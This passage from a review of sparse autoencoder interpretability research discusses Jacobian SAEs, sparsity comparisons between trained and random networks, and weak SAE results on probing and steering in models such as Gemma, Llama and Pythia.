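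The Jacobian describes only tiny changes, so an output latent with a small sensitivity to an input latent might still change a lot when the input changes more. To check, Farnik and colleagues lowered input latents by 1 from a typical value of about 2.5. The Jacobian predicted the size of the change in the output latent almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. The relationship between one input latent and one output latent was usually close to a straight line.

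Farnik and colleagues then repeated the training on networks with random weights. In the trained networks, the Jacobians were substantially sparser for both ordinary and Jacobian SAEs, and the penalty had a larger effect. Unlike the average auto-interpretability score, Jacobian sparsity distinguished trained networks from random ones. This result supports the idea that training produces computations with sparse connections, not just activations with a sparse description.

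The size of the difference is hard to judge. Farnik and colleagues show it in charts for one layer each of Pythia-410M and Pythia-70M, without a summary figure, and call the finding preliminary. They don't say whether they matched the trained and random networks on reconstruction, although their results show that once the penalty is large, sparser connections come with lower accuracy.

Their measure could also be sensitive to scale, because it counts entries above fixed thresholds. Suppose one network has entries of 0.02, 0.004 and 0.004, and another has entries five times as large. With a threshold of 0.01, one entry counts in the first network and all three count in the second, even though the proportions are identical. When Farnik and colleagues compared ordinary and Jacobian SAEs on a trained network, they used other measures to show that the entries hadn't merely shrunk. Applying the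 same check to the random networks, at equal reconstruction quality, would make the comparison much more convincing.

The Jacobians of ordinary SAEs were only somewhat sparser in the trained network than in the random one, so their latents match the MLP's computation only slightly better than chance. Training with the Jacobian penalty produced latents that were about as readable but had far fewer connections. We therefore can't tell from readability which of two dictionaries is closer to how a layer computes.

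### Probing and steering

If latents were the network's own units, they might also be useful for detecting concepts and controlling behaviour. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

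Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). SAEs sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods turned out to give similar results. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that early gains repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

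Results on steering, which changes activations to influence what a model writes, have been weak too. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, found that simple methods outperformed SAEs at both steering and detecting concepts, and that prompting was the best way to steer.

These tests measure the usefulness of the latents directly, but they only indirectly test whether a network uses them. Researchers train a probe on labels for the concept it has to detect, but they train an SAE without those labels. If a network had separate units for weapons, fraud and threats but none for harmful intent, a probe for harmful intent could beat even a perfect dictionary. Linear probes also outperformed most SAEs on synthetic data, where the features existed by construction. A probe can succeed with a direction that the network doesn't use.

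Researchers often choose a latent for steering based on where it fires, but that may reveal little about what it promotes, as in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A failed steering attempt could mean that they picked the wrong latent or strength, not that the network has no unit that would produce the intended effect.

The negative results are still evidence against the completeness and accuracy of the dictionaries tested, more than against the existence of features. If a latent were the unit a network relied on to recognise harmful intent, it should keep working when the wording changes. Poor performance on unfamiliar prompts is evidence that the SAE had no such latent, because it missed the unit, split it up or mixed it with others.

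### How far the use claim holds

Many latents have directions that the network responds to, in ways that people can partly predict from the latents' descriptions. The best evidence is the classifier experiment and the matched removals in Gemma and Llama, because the researchers chose the latents or tokens before measuring the effect. These results refute the idea that SAE latents are generally patterns in the text that the network doesn't use, but they don't show that it uses every readable latent. In current circuits, reconstruction errors still account for a large part of the computation.

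The stronger claim, that the network computes with an SAE's latents as separate units, has little support for ordinary SAEs. Intervening on a direction can have the expected effect because the direction overlaps with a unit the network does use, and dictionaries that are similarly readable differ greatly in how sparsely their latents connect. Jacobian SAEs and transcoders are better candidates, but they too could describe a computation in steps that the network doesn't take. Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing ordinary, Jacobian and soft-frozen SAEs of equal reconstruction quality on the same layer. The dictionary closest to the network's own units should best predict the effects of interventions that weren't used to train any of them.
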